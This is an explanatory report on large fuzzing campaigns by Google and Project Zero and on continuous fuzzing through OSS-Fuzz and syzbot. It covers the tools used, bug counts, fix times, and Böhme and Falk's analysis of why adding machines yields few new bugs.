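Google engineers began one of their largest fuzzing campaigns, against FFmpeg, before Project Zero existed. FFmpeg is free software for recording, converting and playing audio and video, and Chrome, the VLC media player and many other programs use it. In December 2011, Mateusz Jurczyk and Gynvael Coldwind read a book by the bug hunter Tobias Klein, who had found a vulnerability by hand in FFmpeg's code for an obscure video format. The file containing that code had fewer than 400 lines, and FFmpeg had more than half a million lines by many contributors, so similar mistakes probably existed elsewhere.

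In *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes*, Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014) describe a simple method. They collected about 7,000 media files and added rarer ones to reach more of the code. Then they flipped bits, swapped bytes and cut files short, using AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors. The first round lasted about a week and found around 130 distinct problems. They mention some 2,000 processor cores in their full account, but in a shorter version for Google's security blog, Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014) say they started with about 500. The first week therefore took between 10 and 38 years of processor time. They felt that 10 to 20 percent of the problems were easily exploitable, but nobody confirmed this.

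They repeated the process several dozen times over two years, improving the sample files and adjusting the alterations. Each round typically produced fewer crashes than the one before, but by January 2014 FFmpeg's developers had made 1,120 code changes that credited the pair. If each change corresponds roughly to one problem, the pair found only about 12 percent of the problems in the first week. Michael Niedermayer, the project's maintainer, wrote 750 of the fixes, or about one a day for 23 months.

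Jurczyk and Coldwind still advised people not to open untrusted media files with FFmpeg, or its offshoot Libav, unless they isolated the program from the rest of the computer. They hoped one day to call both projects "fuzz clean", meaning that simple changes to the available sample files no longer caused failures.

### Fonts in the Windows kernel

Documents and web pages can include their own fonts, so an attacker can choose the font file that a computer reads. Before Windows 10, Windows processed these files in its kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. The formats are complicated, and much of the code that reads them dates from the early 1990s. Attackers had already used font bugs several times, including in the Duqu malware.

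In early 2015 Jurczyk examined one self-contained part of the font code by hand and found eight vulnerabilities. The rest was too large to understand this way, especially without the source code, so he started to fuzz it in May. He wanted to use Google's Linux machines, which could not run Windows directly, so he ran Windows inside Bochs, a program that imitates a whole PC in software. This made Windows 20 to 50 times slower, but he could compensate by using thousands of machines.

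Jurczyk took more trouble over the alterations than most earlier font fuzzers had. A font file consists of separate tables, for example for the shapes of letters and the spacing between them, and about ten of these affect whether Windows can load the font at all. Damage to any one of them can make Windows reject the whole file. In a companion article on the techniques, Jurczyk (2016) reasons that fuzzing works best when about half the altered files still load, because such files are on the edge of being valid. If each of the ten tables survives its alterations with probability *p*, the whole font survives with probability *p*¹⁰, so

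*p*¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 0.93.

If he had damaged each table enough to make it fail half the time, only one font in 1,024 would have loaded. He therefore measured how much of each type of alteration each table could tolerate, and set the fuzzer accordingly. The fuzzer found 15 of the 16 bugs with this configuration.

Random alterations had missed the remaining bug. Fonts contain small programs that adjust the outlines of letters, and Windows stops running such a program at the first invalid instruction, so a randomly altered program rarely gets far. Jurczyk spent a few days writing a generator that placed long sequences of mostly correct instructions in real fonts. It found the remaining bug and another that random alterations had also found.

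Jurczyk fuzzed the kernel in three rounds, waiting three or four months between rounds for Microsoft to fix the bugs he had reported. He found 11 bugs in the first round, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, although the later rounds ran longer. He repeated the fuzzing partly to find bugs that more frequent crashes had hidden, since a crash that happens almost every time stops a fuzzer from reaching other bugs.

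Other people already knew about at least two of the 11 bugs from the first round. One, the Pwn2Own bug, was a missing check for a case that is explicitly an error under the published font specification, and changing a single bit could trigger it. The other was used in a working attack program belonging to Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company whose internal files were leaked in July 2015. Windows read from the font how many items to copy and set aside memory for that number, but it always copied the first item, even when the number was zero and there was no room for it. A fuzzer only had to set two neighbouring bytes to zero to trigger this bug.

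These were also the two easiest bugs for the fuzzer to find. Two cases are not many, but they support both the team's assumption that attackers also find the easy bugs and the argument for a deadline.

### An overlooked library

In November 2016 Jurczyk's team ran the font fuzzer again on a kernel that was by then mostly free of font bugs. They found no reproducible kernel crash, but the harness itself crashed once. The cause was in Uniscribe, a Windows library for displaying text in complex scripts such as Hebrew. The harness had been calling Uniscribe indirectly all along, but the library runs outside the kernel. The fuzzing system detected a failure only when Windows restarted, so it had not recorded any crashes in Uniscribe.

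Adapting the system to Uniscribe took a few days, and within another couple of days it had produced more than 80 crashes. According to Jurczyk (2017), Project Zero's reports led Microsoft to fix 29 separate vulnerabilities, eight of which could have let an attacker run code remotely. The description of *BrokenType*, the published set of font-fuzzing tools, lists 19 for Uniscribe, 20 for the kernel and 9 for another font library, all between 2015 and 2019. By either count, fuzzing took only days to find about as many bugs in Uniscribe as it found in the kernel.

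Uniscribe dated back to Windows 2000, and researchers had paid it little attention while they intensively tested the kernel's font code. Jurczyk concluded that modest testing of many programs can achieve more than trying to remove every bug from a few.

### Bochspwn records every memory access

In the font campaign, Bochs served mainly to run Windows on more machines. Jurczyk and Coldwind had earlier used the emulator to find bugs that never cause a crash in normal use. Their tool, Bochspwn, ran an entire operating system in Bochs and recorded the memory accesses of the kernel and every program.

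They were looking for double fetches. For example, a program asks the kernel to copy some data and states its length. The kernel reads the length from the program's memory, checks that it is small enough, and then reads it again to do the copying. Another part of the program can change the length between the two reads, so the kernel copies an amount it never checked. The length almost never changes at that moment by accident, so ordinary tests usually miss the bug. But the two reads occur every time and appear in a log of memory accesses.

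After running Windows in the emulator for a few days, Jurczyk and Coldwind searched the log for places where the kernel had read the same address more than once while handling a single request. They filtered out known false alarms, examined the remaining reports by hand, and sent Microsoft 89 potential issues. Microsoft fixed 37 as flaws that let a program gain extra privileges and classified 13 as able only to crash the machine or make it unresponsive. Most of the others were harmless, although Microsoft was still investigating a few. They therefore put the number of vulnerabilities at around 50. They also saw signs that Microsoft had done extensive variant analysis, which means looking for bugs that resemble one already fixed.

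In 2017 Jurczyk, by then at Project Zero, adapted the idea to a different kind of mistake. When the kernel answers a request, it may send back more memory than it has filled in, and the rest can contain data left over from something else. The source code can look correct. Suppose an answer consists of a 4-byte number and an 8-byte number:

```c
struct answer {
    uint32_t small;   /* 4 bytes */
                      /* 4 unused bytes, added by the compiler */
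    uint64_t large;   /* 8 bytes */
};
```

When a structure holds a 4-byte number followed by an 8-byte number, compilers usually leave a four-byte gap between them so that the second starts at an address divisible by eight. If the programmer sets both numbers and copies the structure to the program that requested it, only 12 of the 16 copied bytes have been set. The other four may hold part of a password or a memory address that helps an attacker get past other protections.

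The new tool, Bochspwn Reloaded, marked every newly allocated piece of kernel memory as unfilled and removed the mark when the kernel wrote real data there. When the kernel copied marked memory elsewhere, the tool copied the mark too. It reported a bug whenever marked bytes reached an ordinary program. *Detecting Kernel Memory Disclosure with x86 Emulation and Taint Tracking* (Jurczyk, 2018) reports 73 issues in Windows, which Microsoft counted as 65 flaws. One leaked a single byte and another leaked 6,672 bytes. Seventeen existed only in 64-bit Windows, where larger memory addresses create more gaps.

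On Windows, this was dynamic analysis with almost no fuzzing. Jurczyk started Windows, opened programs such as Calculator and Paint, and ran more than 800 existing tests of Windows functions, all within a day. Windows ran 32 to 50 times slower than in an ordinary virtual machine. Its kernel had presumably been leaking data during everyday use, but nobody noticed because they lacked a suitable oracle to detect the leaks.

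On Linux, by contrast, several days of testing, including a day with each of two kernel fuzzers, found only one minor leak, which another developer fixed before Jurczyk sent a patch. He then widened the search to any use of unfilled memory and found 15 more bugs, most of which had little effect on security. Linux developers had already put a lot of work into this kind of mistake, and some were testing the kernel with a similar detector at the same time.

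### Five browsers for a thousand dollars each

Ivan Fratric's 2017 test of web browsers is the closest thing in Project Zero's work to a controlled experiment, because he used the same fuzzer and the same number of runs on each browser.

Fratric targeted the DOM engine, which stores a web page as a tree of objects. Scripts on the page can add, move and delete these objects while the browser is still using them, so use-after-free errors are common. He wrote a fuzzer called Domato that generates each page from scratch using a grammar, a set of rules for combining elements, properties and functions. He extracted much of the grammar automatically from Chrome's source code, then edited it heavily by hand because, for instance, a property may accept any text when only a few words have any effect.

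Each browser received about 100 million pages. At ten seconds a page, that is a billion seconds, or about 32 years of machine time. Fratric (2017) estimated that it would cost about 1,000 dollars on the smallest rented machines, which a determined attacker could easily afford. He counted only security bugs in the released versions:

| Browser | Security bugs |
|---|---|
| Google Chrome | 2 |
| Mozilla Firefox | 4 |
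| Internet Explorer | 4 |
| Microsoft Edge | 6 |
| Apple Safari | 17 |

The total is 31, fewer than the sum of the browsers' counts, because some bugs affected more than one browser. Fratric considered most of the differences too small to rank the browsers, but Safari clearly did worse. It had shared a DOM engine with Chrome until a few years earlier, so Chrome's developers had since removed many bugs, Apple's had added many, or both. ClusterFuzz had been testing Chrome since before the two engines separated, which may explain much of the gap. Microsoft's counts were low partly because its browsers had a protection that makes many use-after-free errors very hard to exploit. Fratric found many more bugs when he switched it off.

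He also tried adding coverage guidance to Domato on Internet Explorer. The fuzzer reached steadily more code but found no crash that the unguided version would have missed.

Fratric published Domato and gave Apple a copy. A year later he tested Safari's engine again with the same tool and the same number of runs, and found nine bugs (Fratric, 2018). Six of them affected the released version of Safari, which is the figure comparable to the earlier 17. Only one of the nine was more than a year old, but seven had been in the code for over six months.

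Most of these bugs were therefore probably new. Fratric notes that some may have been older, because he dated them by running the saved test pages on earlier versions, where unrelated changes could have stopped a page from triggering its bug. He had also reported 14 other bugs from runs between the two tests, which accounted for part of the improvement. Still, Apple had the fuzzer, and its programmers were adding bugs that $1,000 of computing time could find. Fratric suggested that Apple was fuzzing the engine with too little computing power to catch new bugs before release.

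### Image decoders on phones

Exploiting a browser bug usually requires the victim to visit a page. But many messaging apps process incoming pictures automatically, so exploiting a bug in their image code may require no action from the victim.

Groß (2020) examined this risk on Apple's devices, where popular messaging apps pass images to a shared component called ImageIO. He wrote a lightweight coverage-guided fuzzer for programs whose source code is unavailable. Fuzzing with it revealed several vulnerabilities, some in Apple's code and others in open-source image libraries, and the developers of that code fixed them. None were in the messaging apps themselves, so the app developers could not have found them by testing only their own code.

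The formats that such a component accepts also change. An outside researcher who later tested ImageIO, in *ImageIO is Apple’s Framework that handles image parsing* (2024), chose KTX2 because the format was newer than Project Zero's work. He also chose EXR because Apple's own new library had replaced the open-source one that Groß tested. He left out WebP because Google's OSS-Fuzz service was already testing it.

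Jurczyk found that Samsung phones supported an image format called Qmage, which hardly any security researcher had heard of. Samsung had added it to its phones' graphics library in late 2014, mainly for pictures in its own apps and themes, but the phones would also decode a Qmage picture that arrived in a multimedia message. Jurczyk recognised the danger only at the end of 2019. The decoder was too large and complex to examine by hand without the source code, so he decided to fuzz it thoroughly (Jurczyk, 2020).

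Fuzzing in January 2020 produced 5,218 distinct crashes, hundreds of them from memory corruption. The number of separate bugs was probably much smaller, since Google's Flash campaign had produced about five crash signatures for every change to the code. The decoder had been on phones for five years, and apparently nobody had seriously tested it with malformed files.

### Fuzzilli alters programs without breaking them

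Browsers also run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and altering bytes at random works badly on it. Take this line:

```js
const b = [a, a];
```

If a fuzzer changes the closing bracket to a brace, the engine rejects the whole script before running it. If it changes `a` to `q`, the script parses but stops at this line because `q` is undefined. The script might still run if the fuzzer changes one digit to another elsewhere, but most changes only test the code that reports errors.

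The most interesting bugs in JavaScript engines are deeper, in the just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used code into fast machine instructions while the script is running. The compiler often assumes, for example, that a variable that has always held a number will continue to hold one. To expose a mistake there, a test has to run without errors for long enough to trigger the compiler and then break one of its assumptions.

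A generator such as Domato can write grammatical scripts, but they often fail when they run. If each statement has a 10 percent chance of stopping the script with an error, only about 12 percent of 20-statement scripts reach the end. It is easier to start with a working script and change it slightly.

Samuel Groß's fuzzer, Fuzzilli, does this, but it does not edit the JavaScript text. It stores each test in an intermediate language, a simpler notation in which every instruction names the values it uses and the value it produces. In simplified form, a test might look like this:

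```
v0 = number 10
v1 = array of v0, v0
v2 = length of v1
v3 = v0 plus v2
```

Fuzzilli can change a constant or an operation, insert new instructions, or copy some in from another test and renumber them. It can also make an instruction use a different value, provided an earlier instruction has already produced it. If it replaces `v2` with `v1` in the last line, the test translates into this JavaScript:

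```js
const v0 = 10;
const v1 = [v0, v0];
const v2 = v1.length;
const v3 = v0 + v1;
```

JavaScript allows a number to be added to an array, and the result here is the text `1010,10`. The script is still grammatical and every name in it is defined, but it now contains a combination of types that a programmer might not have tested. Fuzzilli runs the script and keeps it for further changes if it reaches new code and finishes without an error. Some altered scripts still fail when they run, but far fewer than when a fuzzer uses random bytes.

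In 2021 Fratric adapted Fuzzilli to the newer of Internet Explorer's two JavaScript engines, for which he had no source code, and ran it for several weeks on 100 cores. Fuzzilli found two vulnerabilities in the part of the engine that translates scripts into its internal instructions. It found both early enough that a single machine could have found them.

Fratric also added a similar method to his own fuzzer, Jackalope. It stores a script as a tree built according to a grammar and replaces one branch with another of the same kind, such as one statement with another. With similar computing power, Jackalope found one of the same bugs again and, after about a week and a half, a new one in the just-in-time compiler. Fratric noted that fuzzers that generate scripts from scratch rarely test either of these parts well.

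Without the source code, he could not build the engine with AddressSanitizer or turn on its developers' internal checks, so the fuzzers probably triggered some bugs that went unnoticed. One of the three vulnerabilities appeared only as an occasional crash that looked harmless, and he needed considerable effort to find the cause. Fuzzilli remains a standard tool for fuzzing JavaScript engines, and in 2026 it was the point of comparison for Google's language-model agent Big Sleep.

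### First tests and repeats

The bug counts from these campaigns are not directly comparable. The FFmpeg figure is the number of code changes, many of them unrelated to security. The Qmage figure is the number of crashes, and the 2017 browser figures include only security bugs in released versions. The campaigns also used very different amounts of machine time.

| Target | Method | Machine time | Found |
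|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, 2011–2014 | Random changes to media files | 500 to 2,000 cores, repeatedly | 1,120 fixes |
| Windows kernel, 2012–2013 | Log of memory accesses | A few days in an emulator | About 50 double fetches |
| Windows kernel fonts, 2015–2016 | Tuned random changes, program generator | Up to thousands of emulated PCs | 16 vulnerabilities |
| Uniscribe, 2016 | Tuned random changes | A couple of days to the first 80 crashes | 19 or 29 vulnerabilities |
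| Windows kernel, 2017–2018 | Tracking of unfilled memory | About a day per system tested | 65 leaks |
| Five browsers, 2017 | Pages generated from a grammar | 32 years per browser | 31 vulnerabilities |
| Safari's engine, 2018 | The same | 32 years | 9 vulnerabilities, 6 of them in the released version |
| Internet Explorer's script engine, 2021 | Fuzzilli and Jackalope | Several weeks on 100 cores for each | 3 vulnerabilities |

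The number of bugs found seems to have depended more on how much testing a program had already received than on machine time. Testing with the same 100 million pages revealed two bugs in Chrome and 17 in Safari. Uniscribe and Qmage, which hardly anyone had tested, produced many failures almost at once. The published record probably exaggerates this pattern, because researchers choose targets that look fragile and are less likely to write about a campaign that finds nothing.

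A second test of the same code with the same method usually found much less, as in the later rounds on the Windows font code. But the second test of Safari's engine found mostly new bugs, because the engine was changing quickly. Researchers could also find more bugs again by changing what they counted as a failure. Windows had already been tested intensively when Bochspwn Reloaded found 65 leaks in it, and the harness had been calling Uniscribe for a long time before anyone recorded a crash there.

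People made most of the decisions that led to these results. Jurczyk worked out how much corruption each font table could tolerate, Fratric edited the grammar for Domato, and Groß designed a language for altering scripts. Once the tools existed, others could reuse them with little effort, and the Uniscribe campaign needed only a few days of adaptation. Choosing the target was harder to automate. The idea for the FFmpeg campaign came from a book, a stray crash in the harness prompted the Uniscribe campaign, and Qmage was on Samsung phones for five years before Jurczyk examined it.

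## Continuous fuzzing of open-source software, from 2016

A fuzzing campaign tests only the versions of a program that exist during the campaign, so it misses bugs that programmers add later, as they did in Safari's engine. Chrome's developers had ClusterFuzz to catch such bugs, but few open-source projects had the resources to fuzz every new version. In December 2016 Google opened the same system to them for free, under the name OSS-Fuzz.

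The service accepts projects that have many users or that matter to the world's computer infrastructure. Their maintainers write the harnesses and the instructions for building the software, and Google supplies the fuzzers, the machines and the bug reports. By May 2017 the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day, according to *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017). Many maintainers work in their spare time, so Google also began to pay them for the extra work. A project could receive $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for doing the work thoroughly, with part of the larger sum reserved for efficient harnesses that reached more than 80 percent of the code.

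### Issue 20000

An ordinary bug from January 2020 shows how the service works. Ding and Le Goues reproduce the bug report, number 20000, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*. It concerns Binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. The maintainers had supplied a harness for the disassembler, which translates machine code back into readable instructions.

Kato, Shirai and colleagues explain in *Raise or Check?* (2026) that OSS-Fuzz builds the newest version of each project, by default once a day. ClusterFuzz distributes the builds across Google's machines and fuzzes them with coverage guidance, using libFuzzer, AFL and a similar tool called Honggfuzz. In this case, libFuzzer found an input that made a number in the disassembler too large for its storage, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reported the overflow.

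ClusterFuzz automates several jobs that took people a lot of time in earlier campaigns. It shortens a failing input by removing pieces that aren't needed to trigger the failure, and it compares the failure with known bugs to avoid filing duplicates.

Next, ClusterFuzz works out when the bug appeared. It starts with an old version that handles the shortened input correctly and a newer one that fails, then tests a version halfway between them. If that version fails, the bug appeared in the earlier half of the range, and otherwise in the later half. Each test halves the range, so about ten tests can find one faulty change among 1,000. For issue 20000, ClusterFuzz narrowed the range to two days, 17 to 19 December 2019.

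ClusterFuzz filed the report on 10 January, about three weeks after the change, and at first only the project's members could read it. ClusterFuzz kept running the saved input on new builds. On 11 January, 27 hours after the report, the failure no longer occurred, so it marked the bug as fixed. OSS-Fuzz publishes each report 30 days after the fix or 90 days after the discovery, whichever comes first, so this one became public on 10 February.

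People had to write the harness and fix the code, and the service did the rest. People also have to maintain the harness and build instructions, because changes to the project can break them. Kato and colleagues cite an analysis of OSS-Fuzz's logs in which 9.4 percent of builds failed. While a build is broken, the service cannot test the project's new code.

### From 264 vulnerabilities to 13,000

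After five months, OSS-Fuzz had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, and Chang and colleagues counted 264 of them as potential security vulnerabilities. Seventeen were in FFmpeg, whose developers had already made over a thousand fixes in response to Jurczyk and Coldwind's campaign. Some of the 17 may have been introduced in the three years since that campaign, and others may have been in code that the earlier method did not reach.

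| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
| 2023 | Over 1,000 | 36,000 | Over 10,000 |
| November 2024 | Not given | Not given | Over 11,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | Over 13,000 |

The 2023 figures appear in Kato and colleagues' paper, which also reports that the number of projects had reached 1,320 by August 2025. Google gave the November 2024 total when it announced 26 vulnerabilities found with harnesses that language models had written or improved. The May 2025 total is the latest on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, July 2026), which announced automatic patches for some of the bugs, mentions only "tens of thousands of bugs".

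Google does not say whether the 50,000 bugs include the 13,000 vulnerabilities. If they do, vulnerabilities are 26 percent of the total, and if not, they are 21 percent. The share has changed little since 2017.

### syzkaller writes programs for the kernel to run

OSS-Fuzz works best on libraries that take a string of bytes as input. An operating system's kernel receives much of its input as system calls, which are requests from programs to do things such as open a file or send data over a network. These calls depend on each other. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a number that identifies it, and the program must pass that number back to read from the file. A fuzzer that made up the numbers would mostly test how the kernel responds to requests for files that are not open.

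syzkaller, a coverage-guided kernel fuzzer that Google engineers introduced in 2015, avoids this with written descriptions of the calls. Vyukov (2018), in *syzbot*, gives an example that looks like this in simplified form:

```
open(filename, flags, mode) -> fd
read(fd, buffer, length of buffer)
close(fd)
```

This specifies that `read` needs an `fd`, that `open` produces one, and that the last argument of `read` should match the size of the buffer. Syzkaller can therefore generate a program that opens a file, reads from it and closes it, and then alter the program while following most of these rules. Some descriptions are much more specific. The one for FUSE, which lets ordinary programs provide file systems, gives the number obtained by opening `/dev/fuse` its own type and lists the fields of the messages that may be written to it.

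Each test is a program of up to ten system calls, according to *KGym* (2024). syzkaller keeps the programs that reach new kernel code and alters them further, much as AFL does with files. The descriptions also limit the search, because syzkaller "tests only what's described", in Vyukov's words.

A kernel crash brings down the whole machine, including any fuzzer running on it, so syzkaller runs the kernel under test in virtual machines. According to its documentation, a manager process on a separate, stable kernel stores the useful test programs and the crashes, and restarts the virtual machines.

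The kernel has its own versions of AddressSanitizer and related detectors, as *SyzScope* (2021) explains. These print warnings to the console, and syzkaller has to recognise failures from that text. This is hard because two processors can crash at the same moment and mix their messages letter by letter. By 2018, syzkaller used 14 main rules, 74 sub-rules and more than 400 hard-coded names and phrases to interpret kernel crashes.

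### syzbot reports in public

Since 2017, a system called syzbot has built the newest versions of Linux, run syzkaller on them, and emailed the results to kernel developers. *Syzbot* (Nogikh, 2023) reports that fuzzing the main Linux kernel takes 25 copies of syzkaller and 150 to 200 virtual machines. This is a small operation compared with Google's fuzzing of Flash in 2011, which used 2,000 processor cores, but syzbot runs continuously.

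syzbot publishes its findings on an open website immediately, often with a program that reproduces the crash. OSS-Fuzz keeps its reports private at first. Kernel developers therefore get no head start over attackers who read the site.

While a bug is open, syzbot adds similar crashes to the existing report. According to the syzkaller documentation, syzbot closes the report only when the fix has reached every version it tests, and a similar crash after that counts as a new bug.

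By November 2018 syzbot had reported 1,400 bugs in the main Linux kernel, and developers had fixed 960 of them. Five years later it had detected about 17,000 problems and reported about 6,000 of them to the developers. Its website listed more than 4,800 as resolved. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) counts over 6,500 fixed and over 1,500 open, and *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) counts over 7,000 fixed. *KGym* states that syzkaller's fixed bugs far outnumber all the kernel bugs detected in the two decades before it. But it cites the CVE catalogue, which lists only publicly known vulnerabilities, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

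### Mostly crashes, timeouts and exhausted memory

Because OSS-Fuzz eventually publishes its reports, researchers can study what a large fuzzing service finds. Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 bugs from 316 projects, reported between May 2016 and October 2020. They sorted the most common kinds by the harm each could do:

| Kind of failure | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Timeouts, exhausted or leaked memory, and simple crashes | 52% |
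| Number overflows, failed internal checks and other faulty logic | 23% |
| Reads of memory that is out of bounds, freed or never filled | 14% |
| Writes past the end of a buffer | 2% |

The remaining 9 percent were of other kinds. Most of the bugs in the largest group can make a program stop or slow down, which matters for a server but rarely gives an attacker control of it. The 438 writes past the end of a buffer are much more dangerous, because they may let an attacker run their own code. Only a small share of the recorded bugs produce wrong answers, such as an arithmetic error in OpenSSL that Chang and colleagues mention.

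Some reports are hard to act on because the saved input does not reliably reproduce the failure. Ding and Le Goues classed 13 percent of the bugs as flaky in this sense. Developers had left 86 percent of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12 percent of the others. Among timeouts, 30 percent were flaky, so Kilian and Ingram's claim that OSS-Fuzz has a "near-zero false positive rate" is too generous for timeouts, though it may be fair for memory errors that ClusterFuzz can reproduce.

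### Five days or 324

Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz detected bugs a median of 5 days after their introduction. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, found that the median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days, although developers typically fixed bugs within 2 days of the report.

The main reason for the difference is probably how the researchers dated the bugs. Ding and Le Goues used the range of versions that ClusterFuzz had identified. ClusterFuzz can search only the versions it can build and test, so a bug older than the project's harness may look new. Keller and colleagues instead looked up when the lines altered by the fix had last been changed. By their dating, 47 percent of the bugs were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. But they could trace only about 8,000 of roughly 31,000 bugs with a recorded fix, and a fix may alter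 lines that are older or newer than the mistake.

Keller and colleagues compare their 324 days with a median of 438 days in earlier research on security bugs, and suggest that OSS-Fuzz has shortened the lifetimes of bugs. That is plausible, but the earlier research covered different projects and bugs found in many ways. Bugs that a fuzzer can trigger may also be easier to find.

The old bugs also explain why reports are so frequent at first. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, usually one a day, in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36 percent of the projects and the second in 20 percent. By the 26th session the figure was below 5 percent, and after that it settled at a median of 2.19 percent. At that rate, daily fuzzing finds a bug in a project on about eight days a year.

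The later bugs seem to come largely from changes to the code. Keller and colleagues found that reports became less frequent over time in 95 percent of projects. When they left out bugs that predated the fuzzing, only 52 percent showed a decline, hardly more than chance. The developers had worked through the backlog of old bugs, but there is little sign that they had learned to introduce fewer new ones.

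Fixes were usually quick. Ding and Le Goues measured a median of 5.3 days until ClusterFuzz confirmed a fix, and developers met the 90-day deadline for 90 percent of the bugs they fixed. Of all bugs, 22 percent had no confirmed fix. Some bugs crash a program so often that the fuzzer rarely gets past them. Fixing these would have helped the fuzzer find more bugs, but developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 for others.

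Linux bugs take longer to fix. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs and found a median of 35 days from the first crash to the fix, with 13 percent taking more than a year. On average, about a third of the measured time passed after developers had accepted the fix but before syzbot confirmed it.

### How many are vulnerabilities?

OSS-Fuzz labelled 21 percent of the bugs in Keller and colleagues' study as security-related. The label depends mainly on the type of failure, and nobody has to show that an attacker could use the bug. The type can reveal little about the danger, as in issue 20000, where an unsigned number (one that cannot be negative) overflowed. The C standard requires such a number to start again from zero, and programmers sometimes rely on this. But if the program then uses the result as the size of a buffer, it may write outside the buffer.

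Counting CVE numbers gives a far lower figure. Ding and Le Goues found them for only 98 of the 23,907 bugs, and 80 of those were dangerous reads or writes of memory. This undercounts vulnerabilities, because someone has to request each number and many maintainers do not. The number of bugs an attacker could have used lies somewhere between the two figures, and the records cannot narrow the range much.

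Some failures are also more serious than they look. About a quarter of the Linux reports that Bai and colleagues studied described a warning or a hang, but the fixes for 11 percent of these changed code that protects memory. One report contained only a warning from the kernel's networking code. The cause was a bounds check that used the wrong buffer, so the kernel could calculate a position from an address outside the message.

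The totals also don't show how many bugs remain. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes serious bugs in projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years.

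## What years of fuzzing missed, and why more machines find few new bugs

OSS-Fuzz finds many bugs in a project's first weeks and far fewer after that, even when serious ones remain. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much adding machines helps. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but a tester has to keep multiplying the number of machines to keep finding new bugs at a steady rate.

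### Twice the machines for one more bug

Böhme and Falk ran libFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 older programs that each contained a known vulnerability. They also ran AFL for at least four days on each of six programs. With repeats, the runs took more than four years of processor time. Böhme and Falk removed the sample inputs that came with the OSS-Fuzz programs because libFuzzer often stopped making progress almost at once when it used them.

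They simulated extra machines by taking the records of ordinary runs and dividing all the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if the fuzzer had generated inputs faster. Their result that 512 machines repeat six hours of discoveries in under a minute therefore follows from that division. Real machines would achieve it only if they shared every useful input immediately. In a preliminary test with up to 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that shared nothing, adding machines helped little more than it did with blind fuzzers.

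The result about new bugs comes from measurements. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, each doubling of speed added roughly the same number of finds, and this straight-line pattern accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Code coverage grew similarly on most programs and more slowly on some. On the network analyser Wireshark, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than the equivalent of 8.

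The explanation is that some bugs are far easier to trigger than others. If a random input triggers a certain bug with probability *p*, the chance that a fuzzer has found it after *n* inputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This is close to 0 while *n* is much smaller than 1/*p*, and close to 1 once *n* is several times larger than 1/*p*. Summing it over all the bugs in a program gives the number of bugs the fuzzer should have found.

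Suppose one input in a million triggers a program's easiest bug, one in two million triggers the next, one in four million the one after that, and so on. A machine that tries a million inputs an hour tries 24 million in a day and finds 5.9 bugs on average. Two machines try twice as many inputs, so each bug is as likely to be found that day as the next easier one was with a single machine, and the average rises by only one bug, to 6.9.

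| Machines | Bugs found in a day | Time to match one machine's day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 24 hours |
| 2 | 6.9 | 12 hours |
| 4 | 7.9 | 6 hours |
| 32 | 10.9 | 45 minutes |
| 1,024 | 15.9 | 84 seconds |

The regular halving is an assumption, but Böhme and Falk simulated bugs with a similar spread of probabilities and got curves much like the measured ones. This suggests that real bugs follow roughly this pattern. The law fails if all the remaining bugs are equally hard to find, or if only one is left.

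Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines. Suppose these machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google runs 100 times as many (2.5 million) for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. They also estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google used, would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding one. That looks too low, because five bugs from a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

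The calculation assumes that attacker and defender use the same fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whose comments Böhme and Falk collected, objected that a bug's difficulty depends on the fuzzer, since one that follows the input's grammar can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. A new oracle can also make bugs easier to find, as in Jurczyk's search for leaks in the Windows kernel. The law is therefore a reason to change the method, or to test more programs briefly, when a fuzzer stops finding bugs.

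### The chance that the next input shows something new

A tester whose fuzzer has found nothing for a week can estimate whether it is worth continuing. Böhme proposed in 2018 that testers treat fuzzing as ecologists treat a survey of wildlife. Each input is a sighting, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as taking a particular branch or crashing in a particular place, is a species. The chance of seeing a new species then has a simple estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good:

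chance that the next input shows something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one input has shown. This works because each of the *n* inputs was equally likely to have been tried last. The last input shows something new only if no other input has shown the same behaviour. If each input shows one behaviour, that is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs, so the chance that the last input showed something new is *f*₁ / *n*. The chance for the next input is almost the same, because one more input changes little.

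For example, if a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and 50 behaviours have each occurred only once, the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is about 1 in 200,000. At a thousand inputs a second, the fuzzer should see something new about every three minutes. New bugs will be rarer, because they are only one kind of new behaviour. If no behaviour has occurred only once, the estimate is zero, which means the chance is too small to measure with *n* inputs.

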